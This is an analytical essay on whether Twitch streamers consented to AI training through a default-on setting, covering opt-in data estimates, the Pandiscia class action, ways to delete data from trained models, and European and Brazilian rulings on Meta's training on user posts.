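A platform can learn little about consent from a switch that stays on. Suppose that 7% of streamers would agree if asked, and that all of them leave the switch on. If one in ten of the rest turns it off, 907 out of 1,000 streamers still have it on, and 70 of those would have agreed. That is 7.7%, barely more than the 7% among all streamers. If nine in ten of the rest turned it off, the figure would be 43%. Leaving a setting on is good evidence of agreement only when nearly everyone who objects has turned it off, and platforms rarely make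 that easy. According to EPIC's *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers* (2026), Google, Meta and OpenAI do not clearly link to their opt-out forms from their homepages or privacy policies.

No large platform, including Twitch, seems to have published the share of its users who have turned AI training off. That figure would be useful mainly as a minimum for the share who object.

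Refusals can be defaults too. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), which measures how websites opt out of AI training, records whether the site's owner or a software vendor set each signal. If a vendor set it, an AI company could fairly argue that the owner may never have thought about the question. By the same reasoning, a streamer who leaves Twitch's switch on its default of consent may never have thought about it.

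In the model by Carroll and colleagues, a default is best when the same option suits most people and whoever sets the default knows which option that is. Requiring an active choice is best when people differ widely and tend to procrastinate. Streamers do differ. One may welcome better captions, while another may object because she earns her living as a voice actor. The model also assumes a planner who wants what is good for the people choosing, whereas Amazon gains when streamers allow training.

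### How much video volunteers could supply

The hours of video an opt-in system would yield equal the number of streamers times the hours each one streams times the share who agree. Both PPC Land and Finet's *Twitch Streamers Sue Over Alleged Use of Their Content* report that the class action complaint against Twitch puts the number of people who go live each month at 3.2 million to 6.9 million. The middle of that range is about five million.

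The average number of hours is less certain. The estimate below assumes 10 a month, which is roughly close to the average for the man who brought the lawsuit. He has more than 900 followers and, according to PPC Land, has streamed for over 1,000 hours in about ten years, or a little more than eight hours a month. He is only one streamer, so this is weak evidence, but he is not a full-time professional, whose hours would inflate the figure.

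Five million people who each stream 10 hours a month produce 50 million hours of video. If 1% of them opted in, Amazon would receive 500,000 hours a month, and at 0.1% it would receive 50,000. The table shows how long Amazon would need, at several opt-in rates, to collect two amounts that developers have used: the 40,000 hours of gameplay behind NitroGen, the game-playing model by Magne and colleagues, and the 35 million hours of raw video that NVIDIA gathered for its video generator.

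| Share who agree | Where the rate comes from | Hours per month | Time to reach 40,000 hours | Time to reach 35 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Assumption | 50,000 | 24 days | 58 years |
| 0.16% | Empty cookie boxes on the German shopping site | 80,000 | 15 days | 36 years |
| 1% | Assumption | 500,000 | 2 to 3 days | 6 years |
| 5.59% | Empty cookie boxes on Cookiebot's sites | 2.8 million | 10 hours | 1 year |
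| 7% | German users who want Meta to train on their data | 3.5 million | 8 hours | 10 months |
| 38% | Apple's tracking prompt, early 2026 | 19 million | Under 2 hours | 8 weeks |

The borrowed rates measure responses to other choices, so they suggest a range rather than a forecast. The yield also depends on who volunteers. Full-time streamers produce far more than 10 hours a month, but they may have the most to lose by annoying their viewers. If the 1% who agreed were mostly beginners streaming two hours a month, the yield would fall from 500,000 hours to 100,000. However, hours accumulate because permission lasts until the streamer withdraws it. Agreement also rose over the years for both the pension plan and Apple's prompt.

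### How much a model needs

Even the most pessimistic row of the table gives enough video to train a model that plays games. Magne and colleagues drew their 40,000 hours from only 818 creators. At 10 hours a month each, 4,000 streamers, or 0.08% of the total, would produce as much in one month.

However, the hours would have to include the right kind of video. NitroGen depended on creators who show their button presses on screen, and a general request that 1% of people accepted would yield about eight of those 818 creators. A company that needs a rare kind of video from a few hundred people can write to each of them directly, and enrolling five million others doesn't help it.

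Models of chat can be trained on still less data. Fatima and colleagues trained a comment generator on a Twitch dataset with 438 hours of video. A 0.1% opt-in rate would supply more than a hundred times that much every month.

Amazon's research gives a larger benchmark. In 2024 its researchers described VidLA, a model that learns to match video with language. According to PPC Land, they took 20 million YouTube videos from an existing dataset and cut them into about 800 million clips. PPC Land's report gives no total in hours. If Amazon cut Twitch video into 30-second clips, as Fatima and colleagues did, a 1% opt-in rate would yield 60 million clips a month, or 800 million in a little over 13 months. At a 7% rate, collecting 800 million would take less than two months.

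The platform's second claim is strongest for general video generators. To match NVIDIA's 35 million hours within a year using only Twitch, Amazon would need about 5.8% of streamers to agree. That is slightly above the opt-in rate for empty boxes on Cookiebot's websites and slightly below the share of German users who said they wanted Meta to use their data. Asking first could therefore yield enough data for a model of this size if Twitch used a well-designed prompt, but probably not if it buried a switch in the settings.

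### The platform's best replies

The comparison with NVIDIA's 35 million hours already allows for the video that developers discard, because that figure is from before filtering. A defender of the default could object that 500,000 hours from volunteers would shrink to 20,000 if developers kept only about 4%, as NVIDIA did with its clips. But NVIDIA's total shrank too. Its clips averaged at most 21 seconds, so the 200 million it kept amount to at most roughly 1.2 million hours, assuming they were of typical length.

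Filtering also weakens the case for taking everyone's streams. Most gaming streams would fail filters like NVIDIA's, so a company building that kind of generator would discard them whether or not their owners had agreed. The usable video would come mainly from people who cook, make music or film outdoors, and Twitch could ask those people first.

A stronger objection to opt-in is the amount of video used to train general video models. At an opt-in rate of 1%, Amazon would need almost six years to gather as much as NVIDIA did, and by then the model would be out of date. This objection holds only if Twitch must supply all the video. PPC Land reports that Amazon's documentation for Nova Reel, its video generator, lists licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available data among its sources. Amazon could combine volunteers' streams with data from other sources, or use the streams to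 adapt an existing model to live video. Amazon has not said how many hours of Twitch video it needs, so nobody outside the company can tell whether opt-in would provide enough.

The strongest reply is that opt-in data could be biased. People who volunteer differ from those who don't, and a model trained only on volunteers' data could work worse for everyone else. In the German survey, 10% of men wanted Meta to use their data, compared with 4% of women. If a platform with equal numbers of men and women collected data at those rates, men would supply about five hours of video for every two from women. This would matter for captions, the one use that Twitch has described, because a speech model must be trained on many kinds of voices. Streamers with unusual accents may have the most to gain from better captions, but they won't necessarily opt in.

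The platform can fairly argue that default-on data would probably be more representative, because few people opt out. The data would underrepresent streamers who follow the news about Twitch and feel strongly about AI, since they are the ones who opt out, but if they are only a few percent of streamers, their absence changes the mixture very little.

Twitch could recover much of that advantage without including streamers by default. It could discard men's video until the two groups were equal, which in this example would remove about 43% of the hours. At a 7% opt-in rate, 2 million hours a month would remain. It could also ask more often in languages and categories where few people had agreed. These remedies work better for differences that a platform can measure, such as language, than for hidden ones, such as how openly someone talks about their private life.

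How much bias matters also depends on the model. Magne and colleagues trained a working model, NitroGen, on videos from creators who had all chosen to display their controllers, which made them a very unusual sample of people who play games. A sample that unusual would be a bigger problem for a model that transcribes speech for the public.

Volunteers who understand the training may also behave differently from everyone else. In the bargaining experiment, people who agreed to AI training and read how it would work rejected more unfair offers than people who didn't know about the training. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like the people who didn't know. Streamers who understand that a model is learning from them might talk more carefully, so the model would learn from slightly less natural speech. A platform could avoid this by keeping people uninformed, but that would be a poor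 defence of opt-out, which depends on people knowing that they can refuse.

Twitch could run a small, inexpensive test to find out how many streamers would agree. It could show a prompt with two equal buttons to a random 1% of its streamers, about 50,000 people, before their next broadcast. If 7% of them said yes, the true rate among all streamers would almost certainly be within half a percentage point of that. Twitch would also learn which kinds of streamers had agreed, and so how biased that group was, before it took any data from the other 99%.

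## The class action against Twitch: does a setting left on count as agreement?

Twitch did not ask its streamers for permission, so a court may have to decide whether their silence counts as consent. On 20 August 2026, eight days after Twitch announced the training setting, a streamer named Warren Pandiscia sued Twitch and Amazon in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. He mainly alleges that Amazon never obtained streamers' consent, as Chen (2026) reported in *Twitch and Amazon hit with lawsuit for training AI with streamers' content*. He wants to represent every creator whose content trained Amazon's AI products without their consent, a group he thinks includes millions of people.

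Pandiscia lives in Connecticut and streams himself building LEGO sets and playing video games. According to The Next Web's *Twitch and Amazon face a class action over livestream AI training*, he has spent tens of thousands of dollars on equipment, props and subscriptions. He turned the setting off when he learned it existed, so his own case is mostly about what Amazon did, or may have done, before then.

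In late August the docket listed no judge, and neither company had filed a response, so the 37-page complaint is one side's account of the facts. Much of the case depends on the wording of Twitch's documents, which is easier to check.

### What Twitch rewrote on 12 August

On the day it announced the setting, Twitch changed its Terms of Service, which contain the content licence, and its privacy notice, which describes how the company handles personal information. The table lists the changes as The Next Web and PPC Land's *Twitch and Amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed AI training* report them from the complaint.

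| | Until 11 August 2026 | From 12 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence: purpose | "in connection with monetizing the Twitch Services" | "in connection with Twitch and/or its affiliates' business" |
| Licence: storage | No comparable wording | Anyone who streams is "directing Twitch to also cache and/or store" the content |
| Privacy notice: uses | Running and developing the service, security, accounts, recommendations, advertising, fraud prevention and usage trends | Adds improving technology, including AI, and developing "our generative AI models and services" |
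| Privacy notice: promises | No weaker protection for information already collected without the person's consent; notice and a chance to decline before sharing with third parties | Unchanged |

The old purpose clause had been in force since October 2023. Evidence for these changes comes from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, as well as from Pandiscia's lawyers. ConductAtlas recorded the old clause in July under the heading *Twitch may monetize User Content license*, and its *Change record* (2026) shows the new AI wording in the privacy notice on 13 August.

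The old clause tied Twitch's rights to making money from Twitch, but the new one extends them to anything its affiliate Amazon does, including selling AI models to other companies.

The new storage wording covers each video clip, audio segment, image and piece of text separately. Developers cut video into these same units for training, so the clause looks suspicious beside the new setting. It may have a more ordinary explanation, though. US copyright law shields platforms from some claims over material they store at a user's direction, so a company worried about background music in clips has good reason to put in writing that users direct the storage.

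Too Long Didn't Read's annotated copy of the new privacy notice, *Privacyverklaring Twitch.tv (Privacy Notice)* (2026), points out that the notice does not describe any way to opt out. The notice also does not specify whether the data used for AI includes chat messages, viewing habits or support requests. For details, Twitch linked to Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, but Pandiscia's lawyers reached an error page when they followed the link on 20 August.

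### Whether the old licence was already enough

Pandiscia argues that by rewriting the licence, Twitch effectively admitted that the old one did not let Amazon train on streams. Otherwise, he says, Twitch would not have needed a wider purpose clause. He also argues that the opt-out setting would be meaningless if Twitch already had the right to use everything.

Neither inference is strong. Companies often reword contracts to prevent disputes, including ones they expect to win. They also offer choices the law does not require, and Kish described the opt-out as a response to what the community wanted. If courts treated every new choice as an admission that the company had lacked permission, companies would have a reason to offer fewer choices.

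Twitch's better defence is the broad licence streamers had already granted. The licence is "unrestricted, worldwide, irrevocable, fully sub-licenseable", and it lets Twitch modify users' content and create derivative works from it. WpStream quoted that language before the August changes and noted that the licence also covers a streamer's name, likeness and voice. It searched the old terms for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "generative" and found none of them. WpStream concluded that this omission made the licence stronger, because general wording can cover later technologies without naming them.

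That is slightly overstated. WpStream relies on the phrase "now known or later developed or discovered" to cover future inventions, but the phrase describes media channels, and a video generator is not obviously a channel. Whether a trained model is a derivative work of each video it learned from is also disputed. But permission to "use" and "reproduce" content is broad enough that Twitch may not need the wording about future media or derivative works.

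The harder problem for Twitch is the old purpose clause, which WpStream did not discuss. In full, it read, "Twitch can exercise these rights in connection with monetizing the Twitch Services." Pandiscia reads it as a limit. However, because the wording is "can" rather than "can only", Twitch could argue that the clause only confirms that the company may, for example, run advertisements beside a stream, and that the rest of the grant stays unrestricted.

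Two ordinary rules of interpretation help Pandiscia. Courts prefer a reading that gives every sentence some effect, and a sentence permitting one use would have no effect if the licence already permitted every use. Courts also tend to resolve real ambiguity in a standard contract against the company that drafted it. The question still looks close. Even if Pandiscia wins on this point, Twitch could argue that training a caption model helps the company make money from its streaming service. That argument would be much harder to make for a video generator that Amazon sells to other businesses.

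He has a narrower argument that does not depend on the word "can". Under the old terms, Twitch's rights in live and recorded video end when a creator deletes the video or closes the account, apart from some listed exceptions that do not include AI training. So if Amazon kept training on a video after its owner had deleted it, it could not defend itself by pointing to how broad the original grant was. The argument would help only some streamers, because the clause applies "once you delete" the content. Most recordings on Twitch disappear when their storage period runs out, and a court might not count that as the streamer deleting them.

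### The four claims

Pandiscia's claim for breach of express contract, which may be his strongest, rests partly on the two promises in the privacy notice. One is that Twitch will not weaken its protection of personal information it already holds unless the person consents. A stream contains a person's face and voice, which are personal information as well as content. Twitch could therefore have a valid licence to a video and still have broken its promise about the personal information in it.

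The promise about third parties is less certain, because Twitch may argue that its parent company, Amazon, is not a third party. Twitch's *Japan Privacy Notice* said that Twitch would use the information of users in Japan jointly with companies that Amazon controls, so Twitch did disclose sharing within the group, at least in Japan. But the notice limited joint use to purposes described in the main privacy notice, which did not yet mention AI training.

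Amazon has a separate defence to this claim. Pandiscia accuses both companies of breaking the contract, but Twitch's terms describe an agreement "between you and Twitch". He will have to explain how Amazon became bound by its subsidiary's promises.

The claim for breach of implied contract names only Twitch. Twitch's terms forbid users from using data-mining tools, robots or scrapers to extract data from the site. Pandiscia argues that creators reasonably understood these rules to mean that nobody would copy their videos in bulk. This argument is weak because rules that restrict users do not amount to a promise that Twitch will restrict itself. Courts are also reluctant to infer an unwritten agreement when a written one covers the same subject. The part of the claim based on the duty of good faith is more promising. Under that duty, a company may not use its powers under a contract to deprive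 the other side of what they bargained for.

Pandiscia's fallback claim is unjust enrichment, in case the court decides that no contract governs the training. He argues that the companies took something valuable without paying and should give up what they gained. He cites Google's payments to Reddit as evidence that such data has a market price.

The last claim falls under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws. Pandiscia relies on the right to privacy in the state constitution, streamers' contractual rights, and a wiretapping statute that he says Amazon broke by intercepting streams and chat in transit. He does not sue under the wiretapping statute directly, so he cannot seek its damages of $5,000 per violation for now. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs can win restitution and court orders but not damages.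 The claim includes his demand that the companies delete the data.

The lawsuit does not claim copyright infringement, the usual basis for suing an AI developer. The owner of an American work generally has to register it with the US Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and Twitch streams are not registered. Pandiscia could register his own videos, but not those of millions of other people. Leaving out copyright also avoids a dispute over fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission and that AI developers regularly invoke.

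The omission is risky because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are really complaints about copying. Twitch and Amazon will probably argue that it overrides these claims. The unjust enrichment claim is the most vulnerable because the enrichment consists of having used the videos. The claims based on privacy promises are safer because breaking a promise to ask first is a different wrong from making a copy.

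### What Pandiscia cannot yet prove

Pandiscia has no direct evidence for the most important factual allegation in the case, that Amazon trained commercial models on Twitch streams. He makes the allegation "on information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use when they think something is true but cannot confirm it, often because the other side holds the records.

Pandiscia's reasoning concerns Nova Reel, a model that Amazon launched in December 2024 and charges for by the second of generated video. Amazon's documentation lists "proprietary" data among the model's sources, and Pandiscia infers that this includes Twitch videos because Amazon owns Twitch. The inference is reasonable but far from certain, because Amazon also owns a film studio and a great deal of other video. He does not allege that any model has produced something resembling his streams.

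He also cites the Amazon research that used 20 million YouTube videos, and a separate lawsuit in which YouTube creators accuse Amazon of bypassing technical barriers to get their work. At most, this evidence shows that Amazon wanted a lot of online video. PPC Land points out that Amazon would not have needed to bypass anything at Twitch, because it already controlled the servers.

Minton's answer in 2024 is the best evidence that some training took place. He said "Yeah, for sure", then described the use as "in a prototyping, not in any kind of production scale, capacity". This helps Pandiscia show that Amazon used streams before anyone could opt out, but it also helps Amazon because it suggests that the use was small and did not lead to a product.

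The same remark complicates Pandiscia's argument about timing. He argues that deadlines for suing should not have started to run while creators could not have discovered the training, yet he also relies on a Twitch executive's statement at a press event two years earlier. Amazon can reply that anyone could have read about it. Pandiscia can fairly answer that most people who stream from home do not follow conferences for technology investors and executives, and that Twitch could have told them in its privacy notice.

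Pandiscia also relies on his remark that privacy rules and user trust limited the training, arguing that the companies knew about these limits in 2024 and went ahead anyway. But knowing about the limits does not mean the companies broke them. If Amazon used only a few recordings, or used them in a way its lawyers had approved, the remark would be evidence of care.

The proposed class consists of people whose content Amazon used for training without their consent. Nobody can identify them without Amazon's records, and the court would have to decide both whether Amazon used their content and whether they consented before it could list the members. Pandiscia himself might not be one of them. Courts dislike class definitions that depend on who wins, so his lawyers may have to narrow this one, for example to everyone who streamed between two dates. They evidently wrote the complaint quickly, since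 they list two different states of incorporation for Twitch and get its name wrong in one heading.

Amazon and Twitch will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case before they hand over any records. At that stage, a judge assumes that plausible factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The court could therefore rule on the meaning of the old licence without anyone learning what Amazon trained on. If the judge allows the case to continue, Pandiscia's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath.

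A dispute over private arbitration, which ends many consumer class actions early, seems less likely than usual because Twitch's terms send disputes to the federal court where Pandiscia sued or to a state court in San Francisco. He quotes that clause in the complaint.

### When silence binds a user

Twitch's terms say that anyone "registering, downloading, accessing, or using" the service enters a binding agreement, according to the version captured in September in ConductAtlas' *Twitch Terms of Service*. American courts decide for themselves whether a user agreed. In *Kroskey v. Elevate Labs, LLC* (2025), the court where Pandiscia sued examined whether a company had given reasonably conspicuous notice of its online terms and whether the user had unambiguously agreed to them.

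The same approach applies when a company changes its terms. In *Douglas v. United States District Court* (2007), a telephone company had posted a new contract on its website without telling existing customers. The federal appeals court that covers California held that customers have no duty to keep checking a contract for changes, and that a man who kept using his telephone without knowing about the new terms had not accepted them.

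That reasoning weakens Twitch's case if Pandiscia is right that the company did not notify streamers directly. How much the lack of notice matters depends on when Amazon used a video. If Amazon trained on it before 12 August, a setting left on does not show that the streamer agreed, because nobody could have changed it then. The new licence does not help Twitch much either, since a contract normally governs what happens after the parties accept it. For that earlier training, Twitch has to show that the old terms already allowed it.

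For older recordings that Amazon uses from now on, Twitch can point to the new licence. But it also promised not to weaken the protection of information it had already collected unless the person consented. Twitch kept this promise to everyone who did not opt out if leaving the setting on counts as consent, but broke it to nearly all of them if consent requires the person to do something. Requiring an action is the more natural reading, because a promise to ask for consent would offer little protection if the company could assume the answer.

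Twitch has a stronger case for new streams. Someone who read about the setting in August, left it on and went live in September knew the terms and chose to continue. Twitch could extend that argument to almost every active streamer by emailing them a clear explanation or showing one before their next broadcast. This would take little effort, but it wouldn't help Twitch justify training that had already happened.

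Twitch may also argue that the case is unsuitable for a class action because some streamers knew and others did not, so the court would have to find out what each of several million people had read. Pandiscia replies that Twitch treated everyone alike, enrolling every account without writing to any of the account holders.

A court would look for notice and some outward sign of agreement, whereas the experiments on defaults measure whether streamers would have said yes to a fair question. A streamer who never heard of the setting has not legally agreed, even if she would happily have helped to improve captions. One who dislikes AI but impatiently clicks "Accept" on a clear prompt has probably agreed.

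### What deleting the data would take

Streamers may care more about deletion than about money. Twitch's current terms limit its total liability to each user to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the past year, whichever is greater. If the court enforced that limit, a streamer who had paid nothing could recover at most $100. Paying that amount to 3.2 million people, the low estimate of how many go live each month, would still total $320 million.

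Pandiscia asks the court to make the companies "identify, segregate, and delete" what they obtained unlawfully and stop using datasets and models "to the extent derived from such material". The instruction is fairly clear for a dataset, which consists of separate files. Amazon would have to find the original recordings, the short clips cut from them, their captions and transcripts, and any backups. Without a record of which channel each clip came from, it could still delete everything from Twitch.

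A model is different because every clip adjusts the same weights. If 2% of a model's training video came from Twitch, its influence would not be confined to a separate 2% of the weights, so Amazon could not stop using the model "to the extent" that it came from streamers. It would have to change the model or stop using it entirely.

Retraining is the dependable way to change the model. Amazon would remove the Twitch clips, start again from random weights and repeat the training on the remaining data. The new model could then learn from the deleted clips only indirectly, if Amazon had used the old model to write captions or generate examples for the new dataset, so Amazon would have to remove those too. Retraining would cost about as much as training the original model, even if the deleted clips were only a tiny part of its data.

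Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining a whole model. In one method, a developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If a streamer's videos are all in one of 20 parts, the developer can remove them by retraining one model, for about 5% of the original work. This works well for occasional requests from individuals but not for a class action. If 100 streamers asked for deletion and each had been assigned to a part at random, the chance that any given part contained none of them would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Amazon would probably have to retrain all 20 models, and Pandiscia's class may include millions of people. If Amazon had put all its Twitch video in a single part before training, it could discard that model and keep the rest.

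Other methods work on a finished model. The developer trains it a little more, but reverses the usual adjustment for the unwanted clips so that the model gets worse at predicting them. At the same time, the developer trains it normally on other clips to keep it from getting worse at everything. This takes much less computing than training a new model, but it is hard to know whether it has worked. Even if a test shows that the model no longer reproduces a certain clip, the clip may still influence how the model draws a face or imitates a laugh, and that influence is hard to detect because the model also learned these things from thousands of other videos. The most convincing check is to compare the result with a model retrained without the clips, but that requires the retraining the method is meant to avoid.

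The method also requires the unwanted clips, because they identify what to remove from the model. If a court ordered Amazon to delete the files first, this kind of unlearning would be impossible.

Pandiscia argues that the right to end Twitch's licence by deleting a video means little once the video is in a training corpus. The YouTube creators suing Amazon go further. According to Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI*, they describe content that an AI has taken in as "not capable of deletion or retraction". This claim makes the harm sound serious, but it also makes deletion harder to seek as a remedy. If nobody can take a video out of a finished model, a judge could remove its influence only by ordering the company to scrap or retrain the model, and might hesitate to do so over a small amount of Twitch footage.

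The burden depends on how Amazon used the streams. If it used them only for prototypes, as Minton suggested, it could delete those models with almost no loss. If it trained a commercial model on them, the court could set a date for retiring that model and require Amazon to train the replacement without the disputed video. Developers replace their models often enough that Amazon might lose little besides the data under such an order. Streamers would have to accept that the old model stayed in use until the retirement date.

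## Meta in Europe: training on user posts without asking first

Pandiscia's lawsuit depends on whether streamers agreed to the training, but in Europe a company may not need their agreement. The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned, and if they can object. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, relied on this rule to train AI on Europeans' posts, after more than a year of dispute with regulators and privacy groups. Twitch is almost certainly relying on it too, because its switch is on by default, like the pre-ticked boxes that the EU's highest court has held are not consent.

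### Meta's two attempts

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults across the EU (*DPC statement on Meta AI*, 2025). The Irish regulator takes the lead on Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland, as a Dutch minister told parliament (Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official gazette). Meta began notifying users in May and planned to start training in late June. Anyone who objected had to fill in a form and explain how the training affected them.

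On 6 June the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. It argued that Meta wanted years of people's posts for AI technology it had barely described, and that the form seemed designed to deter people from using it. It also cited a 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court that Meta could not use legitimate interest to justify its personalised advertising. Noyb thought AI training could hardly qualify if advertising, which pays for the service, did not.

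The comparison with personalised advertising is useful but imperfect. Personalised advertising requires a profile of each user, whereas a language model learns from posts in bulk and its developer does not need to know who wrote them. But a company can quickly stop showing someone personalised advertisements, while it cannot easily remove their posts from a trained model.

Meta paused the plan that month. Kelly and O'Shea noted on the legal news site JD Supra that the Irish regulator did not have to use its power to go to court. The regulator did use that power against X, which had switched on sharing of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and only later added a way to turn it off. In August 2024 X agreed to stop using posts it had collected from Europeans since May. X's case resembles Twitch's more closely than Meta's does.

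Europe's regulators had no common position on AI training, so the Irish one asked their joint board, the EDPB, for a formal opinion. The board adopted Opinion 28/2024 (in Dutch, *Advies 28/2024 over bepaalde aspecten van gegevensbescherming*) in December 2024. It sets out how national authorities should judge plans like Meta's, but does not rule on Meta's plan itself.

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would try again to train its AI on Europeans' posts. *Training of Meta's AI Systems* (2025), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, gives 27 May as the starting date. Meta argued that it was following Google and OpenAI, which had already trained on data from Europeans. Minton later made a similar argument to streamers, saying that almost every service trains by default.

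The Irish regulator's statement of 21 May lists Meta's changes. The company had notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, made the form easier to use, and given people longer to respond. It had also updated its measures for removing identifying details from the data and filtering the model's output. The regulator required a report by October on how well these safeguards worked. Kroet (2025) described this as continued scrutiny in *Meta's AI tool's better, but we're still watching it, says Irish watchdog*.

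The regulator did not declare the training lawful. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, read the statement as implying that the regulator did not object to Meta's reliance on legitimate interest. That seems right, but an implied lack of objection is not a decision that a court can review. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this kind of supervision as voluntary, "engagement-driven" and intended to change products before they launch. In Meta's case, it led to better notices and a better form but did not settle whether Meta should have asked users first.

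In Britain, which has had its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU, Meta restarted months earlier, in September 2024. The British regulator had also got Meta to simplify its objection form and give users longer to object, but made clear that it had not approved the training.

### What the German courts decided

A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from starting the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to begin. It accepted that developing AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no equally effective way to do it with less personal data. It found that Meta's interest outweighed its users' interests, mainly because Meta would use only public posts (which search engines could already find), would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and had given people a real chance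 to object or make their posts private.

Each of those reasons depends on something Meta had done, so the ruling is of limited help to a platform that has done less. The ruling also followed only a quick, preliminary examination in an emergency case, and the court did not refer any questions to the EU's highest court.

Hamburg's data protection authority had been considering an emergency measure of its own. According to ICLE, it sent Meta a letter the day after the Irish statement, opening a hearing that might have led German officials to override the Irish regulator. It dropped the measure after the Cologne ruling and said it preferred a common European approach. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig, rejected an application by a Dutch foundation, SOMI. The court held that SOMI had waited too long for the matter to be urgent, so the ruling gives little guidance on whether the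 training was legal.

Meta has therefore won in court twice without a full trial on the legal basis for its training.

### Brazil stopped the training first

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, was stricter. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to suspend the training immediately or pay 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Brazilian law also recognises legitimate interest as a legal basis, but the authority thought Meta was probably wrong to rely on it. It also found that Meta had told users too little, made it too hard to refuse, and not protected children's data. Meta switched off some of its AI features in Brazil while it negotiated.

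The suspension lasted until 30 August. Meta agreed to notify people in its apps and by email, simplify the objection form, wait 30 days before using anything, and leave out users under 18 for now.

Brazil used an order to obtain in two months roughly the safeguards that took Ireland almost a year. But Meta kept Europeans' posts out of training for longer, because it had voluntarily paused there and waited for the board's opinion. Both authorities obtained a better opt-out, but neither required Meta to ask users before training on their posts.

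### The three-step test, applied to a stream

A company that relies on legitimate interest has to pass three steps, and it loses the legal basis if it fails any of them. The company does the assessment itself before it starts, and regulators can check it afterwards, as an Irish data protection commissioner confirmed in April 2026 (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). The board's opinion notes that the GDPR does not rank the legal bases, so a platform need not try consent before relying on legitimate interest.

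The EDPB's most detailed examples are in its draft guidelines of 7 July 2026 on scraping for generative AI, which were open for comment until 30 October. The guidelines cover only personal data that a developer takes from outside its own organisation, though the EDPB adds that data protection law still applies to a company's own data. Its doubts about consent therefore concern strangers' data, not the data of streamers, whom Twitch can ask directly. Amazon is a separate company from Twitch, but it could hardly claim that it cannot reach streamers when its subsidiary has their email addresses.

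The three steps are the same for scraped data and a platform's own data, so the examples still indicate how regulators might judge training on live streams.

The company must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real. Commercial AI development can qualify. For a general-purpose model with no settled use, the board recommends at least stating the objective, including whether it is commercial or scientific and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. Twitch would probably pass this step for captions. It would have more trouble with the "broad stance" that Kish defended in place of a list of uses, because streamers can't weigh an interest against their own without knowing what it is.

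The second step is necessity, which requires the company to show that the training serves the interest and that no equally effective method would intrude less. Whether opt-in would work as well is therefore a legal question. In 2025 noyb argued that if even 10% of Meta's roughly 400 million European users agreed, Meta would have enough data to learn Europe's languages. For Twitch, even a low opt-in rate would yield plenty of video for many kinds of model. Amazon could answer that volunteers are a biased sample, so asking would not be equally effective, and the Cologne court's acceptance of Meta's case would help Amazon. But Amazon would have to be able to prove necessity, which it could hardly do without saying how much video it needs.

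The necessity test also limits what the company can take from each stream. A model that learns to play games doesn't need the streamer's face-cam window, which software could crop out. A captioning model needs the streamer's voice but not footage of their bedroom. A single permission for the whole channel is hard to defend under this test if Amazon uses everything on the channel for every purpose.

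In the third step, the company weighs its interest against the interests of the people whose data it uses. The board tells regulators to consider what the data reveals, how its use could affect those people, and whether they could reasonably have expected that use.

A streamer can reveal more than someone writing a Facebook post, who usually chooses the words before publishing. The streamer may talk for hours without being able to take anything back, and a parent or a prescription bottle can come into view at any time. The possible harm also depends on the model. In one of the board's examples, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no extra measures to protect the recordings or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, a company could generally rely on it to train a text generator only on material that people had clearly made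 public, with safeguards against memorising it. Twitch's setting permits both a caption model, which is closer to the second example, and a model that imitates how streamers speak, which is closer to the first.

In the board's view, people can expect outsiders to train on their posts if the platform is freely accessible and warns them about scraping, but not if it forbids scraping. Twitch's terms forbid scraping, and its privacy notice did not mention AI until August 2026, so streamers had little reason before then to expect training by an outside company or by Amazon. The new notice helps Twitch's case for later streams, though the board warns that telling people about a use is not enough to make it something they should expect.

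One advantage Twitch has over Meta is that it deletes most recordings within 60 days, while Facebook holds posts written nearly two decades before anyone proposed training a chatbot on them. Unless Amazon kept copies, most of the Twitch video it can use now was broadcast after the announcement, though highlights and clips can be older.

Regulators have been stricter about private messages than about public posts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, that several technology companies had planned to train on private messages that people's AI agents could read. It told them this would break the GDPR, and they agreed not to do it. Twitch's definition of channel content does not include private messages, so this restriction does little for streamers. But it shows that the regulator will prohibit a use entirely if it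 finds the intrusion serious enough, rather than ask for a better opt-out.

### Health, beliefs and faces

The GDPR has stricter rules for special categories of data, such as information about someone's health, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. Even if a company passes the three-step test for legitimate interest, it may use this data only under a further exception. The exceptions most likely to apply are explicit consent and the one for information that people have clearly made public themselves.

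A streamer who tells 300 viewers about her depression has probably made that information public. The exception does not cover what she says about her brother's depression, because that was his to disclose. Nobody can reliably separate these two kinds of disclosure in millions of hours of speech.

In 2019, the EU's highest court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", since it cannot vet every page in advance. The EDPB proposes allowing similar reasoning for scraped AI training data if the company picks up sensitive data only incidentally, cannot tell beforehand where it is, and takes measures to stop the model from spreading it. The company must filter sources before collecting, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any, and test whether anyone can extract such data from the finished model.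 The Cologne court drew on the same judgment for sensitive information that Meta's users had posted about other people.

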